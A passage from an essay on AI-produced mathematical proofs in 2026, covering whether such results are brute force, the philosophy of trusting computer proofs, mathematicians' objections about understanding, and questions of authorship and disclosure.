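The remark about a person with enough time doesn't separate the two eras, because such a person could also have written the 17 million lines. Automatic checking doesn't separate them either, because Lean checked every step of the Riemann proof and of the nine Erdős solutions. The remaining claim, about ideas, is mostly right about the older programs, though the program that Appel and Haken used for discharging produced strategies they would not have tried.

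The biggest change is that nobody lists the possible moves beforehand. An annealing program can only recolour an edge, and EQP could only match one equation with another. In the Riemann proof, Claude could bring in theta lifts from a different part of number theory and suggest a chain whose length depends on X, although no one had programmed "use √X theta lifts" as an option. The Ramsey graphs are a less clear case, because an older program could have searched for the rule among the distances if somebody had first thought to describe them by remainders on division by 6. That search would not have proved the rule, since the proof had to cover every t.

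### What brute force would have to mean

Unlike Liu, Dean and Naibo draw no such line. They argue that EQP's proof, the SAT solver's result on Pythagorean triples and FunSearch's cap sets were all found by refinements of generate-and-test, and that all three results have the same low logical complexity. They conclude that neither current nor foreseeable results of this kind count against their main thesis, that settling open questions is inherently difficult for any computational system.

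A statement has complexity Σ⁰₁ if it claims that some whole number passes a test that a program can always finish. The claim that there is a cap set of 512 strings is of this form, because a whole number can encode the strings. The Robbins problem can also be put in this form, although it concerns all Robbins algebras, including infinite ones. By Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, an equation that holds in all of them has a finite derivation from the axioms, and the claim that such a derivation exists is of the right form.

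The Riemann hypothesis does not fit so easily. Jeffrey Lagarias showed that it is equivalent to an inequality about every positive whole number n. Write H for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Then the divisors of n never add up to more than

H + eᴴ ln H.

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the bound is 28.32. A search could have refuted the hypothesis by finding one n whose divisors add up to more than the bound, but testing could not have proved it. Other results of 2026 are further from Σ⁰₁. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture shows that for some c, infinitely many n have a certain property. The invariant subspace problem ranges over operators on an infinite-dimensional space, which whole numbers cannot encode.

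Dean and Naibo could reply that "the Riemann hypothesis has a formal proof" is Σ⁰₁, which is true because a program can check any proposed proof. But in the Robbins case, Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees in advance that a true answer has a derivation, whereas no theorem guaranteed that the Riemann hypothesis, if true, would have a proof. Besides, the same reply applies to every theorem anyone has ever proved, so it sets no limit on what machines can do.

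The claim about brute force has the same weakness. Brute force can mean that a program covers all the candidates. Lander and Parkin's search did this, and so in effect does a SAT solver, whose learned clauses together rule out every possibility. EQP did not, and a language model covers only a tiny fraction of the candidates. Even with only two options for each line, the short version of the Riemann proof would be one of 2⁷⁶'⁰⁰⁰ texts, a number with almost 23,000 digits. Brute force can also mean applying fixed rules without regard to what the formulas are about. EQP did this, but it is hard to see how that describes a program that takes an idea from one field because it resembles a trick in another. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, is right that nobody could solve these problems by brute force in either sense.

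The remaining option is to define brute force as any procedure that proposes something, tests it and tries again. The propose-and-check loop fits this definition, but so does the work of a mathematician who tries a lemma, finds a gap and starts over, so the claim is no longer specific to machines.

Dean and Naibo's main thesis holds up better than their arguments about the examples. No algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, and proving one famous theorem does not change this. AlphaProof Nexus also failed on 344 of 353 problems, as one would expect if open questions are hard. But Dean and Naibo further hold that this theoretical difficulty is at least some guide to the difficulty people face in practice. It is a poor guide, because practice changed enormously between 2024 and 2026 while the theory stayed the same. Their paper opens with old predictions, including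 one by Quaife from 1992 that the Riemann hypothesis and Goldbach's conjecture would one day be fair game for automated reasoning programs. Half of that prediction has come true, although with a kind of program that Quaife could hardly have had in mind.

### Proofs and counterexamples after November

In August, Gowers noted that nearly all the most famous results from language models were counterexamples, which was a fair description at the time. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis breaks this pattern, because it does not settle the question by exhibiting an object. It also weakens the suspicion that AI was only solving the famous problems that happened to suit it. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that people had for decades named this problem as the one to watch. As recently as July, forecasters had expected it to be solved in the 2040s.

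The other well-known results since Gowers wrote are mixed. This list draws on Liu, Pagel and the cases described earlier:

| Date (2026) | Result | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| September | Navier–Stokes equations with a force | A flow that blows up |
| October | Exponential time hypothesis, disproof | Faster algorithms for satisfiability problems |
| October | Kakeya sets in four dimensions have full dimension | A proof about all such sets |
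| October | A weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis | A proof about all the relevant zeros |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | A proof about all the relevant zeros |
| November | Navier–Stokes equations without a force | A flow that blows up |
| November | Matrix multiplication exponent is exactly 9/4 | Fast algorithms, and a proof that none does better |
| December | Invariant subspace problem | An operator with no such subspace |

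Half of the entries rest on an object alone, so the pattern holds as a tendency but not as a limit. The two October results, on Kakeya sets and on zeros, come from OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, about half of which were unverified at release.

Gowers's explanation is harder to test than the pattern. He suggested that people may keep an advantage where success depends on sensing early which approaches are worth pursuing. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge supplied at least part of that judgment by choosing the setting to work in, so the proof doesn't show that Claude could have succeeded without it. According to Torres, Quanta Magazine contrasted this long, expert-guided effort with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. If the manuscript on Kakeya sets was one of the single-prompt results and its proof is correct, it is stronger evidence against Gowers's explanation than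 the Riemann proof is.

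## Understanding and credit when a machine does the work

Mathematicians have disagreed since 1976 about what a proof is worth when a machine did a part of it that nobody can read. In *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time*, Calude (2001) describes audiences who met Appel and Haken's proof with silence instead of applause, and collects the complaints that followed. Paul Halmos complained that a computer's verdict is about as credible as a reputable fortune teller's, and that "we don't learn anything from the proof". The second complaint could be true even if computers never made a mistake.

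### A proof that nobody can survey

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made the best-known argument about trust in computer proofs. By his account, a proof convinces people, can in principle be written out in formal logic, and can be surveyed, meaning that a person can go through it from beginning to end. Nobody can go through the 1,200 hours of reducibility tests behind the four-colour theorem. People accept the tests because engineering and physics give them grounds to believe that such machines work. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem partly from experience, or a posteriori, as they know facts about nature. Most philosophers had taken mathematical knowledge to be a priori, or independent of experience.

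Tymoczko told a story about Martian mathematicians to show the danger. One of them, Simon, is a genius who proves many theorems, but in time he leaves out the longest proofs and just assures the others that they are correct. The others begin to write "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Trusting a computer differs from trusting Simon only because people have empirical evidence that the computer is reliable. The story fits 2026 better than it fitted 1979. If Alpöge had released the 250,000-page prose version of the Riemann proof instead of the Lean files, mathematicians would have been close to the Martians' position, though language models have a worse record than Simon had.

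One reply is that long human proofs have the same weakness. Even Kempe's short proof stood for 11 years before anyone published its flaw. E. R. Swart sorted theorems into four kinds, those a person can prove mentally, those that need pen and paper, those that also need a great deal of time and effort, and those that need a computer. It is hard to say where on this scale proofs begin to depend on experience, since someone who fills notebooks with cases also relies on not losing concentration. This reply answers the claim that computers brought error into mathematics better than it answers Tymoczko, who could accept it and add that people know the longest human theorems partly from experience too.

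Another reply is that anyone can repeat a computation. Calude cites Ludwig Wittgenstein for the contrast between an experiment, which may turn out differently next time, and a proof, which can't. A correct program on a machine that makes no errors is like a proof in this respect. But the three searches for a projective plane of order 10 reached the same answer with different intermediate counts, as repeated experiments tend to do.

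Tyler Burge gave a more ambitious answer in 1998. Anyone who reaches the last step of a fifty-step proof relies on memory for the first. Burge held that memory only keeps the earlier result available and doesn't add a premise about how well one's brain works, so the knowledge is still a priori. What other people tell us can work the same way, and so can a computer's output, as long as there is no particular reason to doubt it. A proof assistant's kernel probably meets that condition, despite last summer's bugs, but a language model that writes prose proofs doesn't, because its users know that it often gets them wrong.

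### Proofs as messages

Writing about software in 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis described how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A proof starts as a message, perhaps on a napkin. If colleagues find it interesting, they pass it around, restate it, use the result in their own work and connect it with other fields. After enough of this, everyone regards the theorem as established. The three thought that formal proofs about programs would never go through this process, because such proofs are too long and dull for anyone to want to read.

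De Millo and his co-authors were wrong about belief, because nobody understood the Riemann proof when the Lean community certified it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) describes how people checked it. Andrew Sutherland at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had compiled the files shortly before noon on the day of the announcement, Simon DeDeo at Carnegie Mellon compiled them a few hours later, and slower checks for redefined symbols were still running. The social process had moved from reading the proof to checking the machine's verification of it. De Millo and his co-authors may still be right about what happens after a proof is believed, because it is hard to borrow a method from 17 million lines that nobody has read.

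In a 1994 article, the geometer William Thurston wrote that the dispute over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about the theorem or its proof. He thought people wanted to understand why the theorem is true as well as to know that it is. He described what mathematicians produce as "human understanding", a phrase that Collas (2026) quotes.

Thurston had learned this from experience. In the 1970s he proved theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that mathematicians began advising each other to avoid the subject. He thought plenty of good questions remained, but the field emptied within a few years. When he turned to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas and teaching others the background they needed, and that field grew. So a field can lose its researchers when one person solves its problems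 too quickly, even without computers.

### What formal checking answers

| Complaint | What a formal proof changes |
|---|---|
| The computer may have made a mistake. | It answers most of this, especially if several independent kernels accept the proof. |
| No person can survey the proof. | A person can survey the statement, and a small kernel, but still has to trust a machine to run the kernel. |
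| Nobody will read the proof, so the community cannot absorb it. | The community can accept the theorem without reading the proof. It cannot take over the methods that way. |
| The proof does not explain why the theorem is true. | Nothing. |

Formal checking can make the last complaint worse. Goldberg compares an ordinary proof to directions for a walk, such as "turn left at that street". A Lean proof is more like instructions to pick up your left foot, move it six inches forward and avoid the pebble, which would get you there without teaching you the route. The comparison is slightly unfair, since formalizing the proof of Scholze's theorem did teach people something about the argument, but they learned it by writing the formal proof themselves.

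### The complaints return

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, made an argument similar to Thurston's in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign that somebody had a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, ideally until a student could read it in a textbook. Solutions were therefore a good proxy for understanding, which was the real goal. AI companies now pursue solutions as a benchmark, and the solutions arrive too fast for anyone to isolate the new ideas or credit the old ones.

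Pierre Deligne is one of the 25. Calude quotes him as saying that he didn't believe in computer proofs like that of the four-colour theorem, partly because a computer's mistakes are hard to find. The 25's 2026 declaration contains no complaint about mistakes, though as recently as June, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) had put plausible but unreliable arguments first on their list of threats in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. Tao's view also changed quickly. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, notes that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier.

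In April, David Bessis, who left research to found a machine-learning company, had criticised the use of theorems as a measure of mathematics. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis 2026), he describes a theorem of his that was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a language to state it in. He then used one of those definitions to settle a classical conjecture, and settling the conjecture made his reputation. He writes that under the unwritten rules, definitions are worth zero points and expository work counts negative. If he is right, theorems were already a poor measure long before machines could produce them.

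M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, responds to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that universities count papers and journals compete for results, so it is strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at it. In the same post Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, repeats the reply about long human proofs. He points out that no single person can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested. That is true, but somebody once understood each part of the classification, and nobody has yet done so for the Riemann proof.

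Timothy Gowers did not sign either. In Gowers (2026), *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, he agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve, and gives an example from when he was about 11. Trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes, he wrote down the differences between successive cubes, and then the differences between those:

- 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- 7, 19, 37, 61
- 12, 18, 24
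- 6, 6

He found that taking repeated differences of nth powers always ends in a constant row, n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This didn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he understood polynomials much better when he met them at school. He objects to the claim that solving problems is only a means. Some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand. He belongs to the first group and doesn't want to tell them that their temperament is wrong. A mathematician writing in Boston Review is more sceptical about the word "understanding". People in the field do mathematics largely because they enjoy it, and "understanding" sounds more respectable, which may be why the word appears in nine out of ten of one department's grant proposals.

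### Grounds for optimism

Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford convened a meeting on AI at the Royal Society in London in October. Green opened it by predicting a possible "golden age of mathematics" but said that much of what mathematicians value is under threat, according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026).

Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, gives a reason why both could be true. In what she calls the checklist model, progress means proving the items on a list of major problems that people drew up fairly recently, and a machine could in principle finish the list. In the generative encounter model, progress has no end, because what counts as worth knowing keeps changing with human purposes and experience. Bernhard Riemann's 1854 lecture on geometry illustrates the second model. Avigad (2026) recounts in *The Future of Mathematics*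 that Carl Friedrich Gauss reportedly chose the topic for which Riemann was least prepared. The lecture didn't solve a problem on any list, but it introduced the idea of a manifold, a space that may be curved, which Einstein needed some sixty years later.

Avigad adds that no training method that rewards finished solutions could have judged Riemann's choices, because their benefits took so long to appear. This is a fair point about how models train, but hiring committees could not have judged those choices either, for the same reason. The optimistic view also depends on people having time to develop such ideas. Goldberg worries that because PhD students train on problems that next month's model may solve in minutes, nobody will be around in twenty years to have the ideas that machines lack.

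### Explanations that come later

Goldberg's main example of a solution that teaches nothing is the Jacobian counterexample, and that description fit the counterexample as Alpöge posted it. Tao then explained why three points collide. Halmos had found no such explanation in the four-colour proof, which left him with no idea why the number is four and not thirteen. Jiang developed a geometric account with AI, so machines can help explain results too.

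The case was favourable, though, because the counterexample fits on three lines, the conjecture was famous, and a Fields medallist took an interest. Most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have none of these advantages. The Riemann proof is famous enough, but Maksym Radziwill of New York University told Quanta Magazine that it doesn't answer the question "why?" at all. Sometimes the explanation never comes. Calude quotes a mathematician who feared that nobody first-rate would work on the four-colour theorem again after it was settled by "totally inappropriate means". Several good teams did, but fifty years later every known proof still needs a computer.

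### Who signs the paper

When Appel and Haken published their proof of the four-color theorem in 1977, John Koch was a co-author of the part on reducibility because he had written programs for it, but the computers got no credit. Since the late 1980s, Doron Zeilberger, a combinatorialist at Rutgers University, has listed his computer as a co-author on many of his papers. He calls it Shalosh B. Ekhad, which is Hebrew for 3B1, the model of one of his early computers.

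Ekhad's contribution is often easy to point to. Take the fact that the numbers in row n of Pascal's triangle, written C(n, k), add up to 2ⁿ. Divide each by 2ⁿ and call the result F(n, k), so that the claim is that each row of F adds up to 1. By a method that Zeilberger developed with Herbert Wilf, the computer looks for a second function G with

F(n + 1, k) − F(n, k) = G(n, k + 1) − G(n, k).

Here G(n, k) = −C(n, k − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹ works. When we sum both sides over all k, the right-hand side cancels to zero, so every row of F has the same total as row 0, which is 1. The computer supplies G, and anyone can check it. Zeilberger's byline credits a machine for a step that he had programmed. The byline is partly a provocation, but readers also learn from it that a computation did real work.

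Language models fit this arrangement badly, because nobody programmed the step. Alper and colleagues, who include Walter Dean, a critic of claims about machine discovery, want credit and responsibility to stay with humans. They also ask authors to disclose their tools and to search for the earlier work behind a result. AI companies have taken other approaches. Quanta Magazine reported in November, in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

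| Who signs | What the byline tells a reader | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A person and a program (Zeilberger) | A program did some of the steps. | The person |
| People only (Leiden Declaration) | Nothing about the machine, unless the paper has a disclosure. | The people |
| The company (OpenAI) | Nothing about who chose the problem, steered the model or checked the result. | The company |
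| The model (Anthropic) | No person claims the mathematics. | Nobody on the byline |

A byline has always assigned both credit and blame, but when a language model does the work, the two may belong to different parties. Someone who types one sentence and gets a correct proof can take responsibility for it, but doesn't deserve admiration for its ideas. Claude's name on the paper about invariant subspaces may accurately reflect who had the ideas, but the model can't be embarrassed by an error or lose a job over one, and the researchers who confirmed the argument can. Alpöge's note on the Riemann hypothesis, which uses the phrase "working with Claude" and identifies the source of each idea, is more informative than any of the four, although readers have to take his word for it.

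Neither kind of name shows how much a result depends on the work of earlier mathematicians. If the claim about Vitushkin's map is right, arguing over whether to credit Alpöge or Claude with the Jacobian counterexample leaves out the person who most deserves credit for the idea.

Disclosure of AI use is becoming common. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share had risen from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, the share was about half, according to Quanta Magazine. These figures count only disclosed use. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, went through a week of new papers in two fields and wrote politely to several authors about their duty to report their methods. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals to require details of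 AI use. As an example, he lists what GPT-5.6 Sol did for his essay, including reminding him of words when he could remember only their definitions.

None of this rewards anyone for explaining a proof that a machine found. Bessis once announced a theorem on the last slide of a talk and never wrote up the proof. He later realised that claiming it had removed everyone else's reason to write it up. Machines that prove thousands of theorems could have the same effect on a much larger scale. Sanderson's *If math is more than proof* (2026) proposes giving "motivated explanations" the sort of academic credit that new proofs have had. At present, van Dobben de Bruyn's account of the Jacobian counterexample earns credit because it contains a new theorem, whereas Tao's is a blog post.
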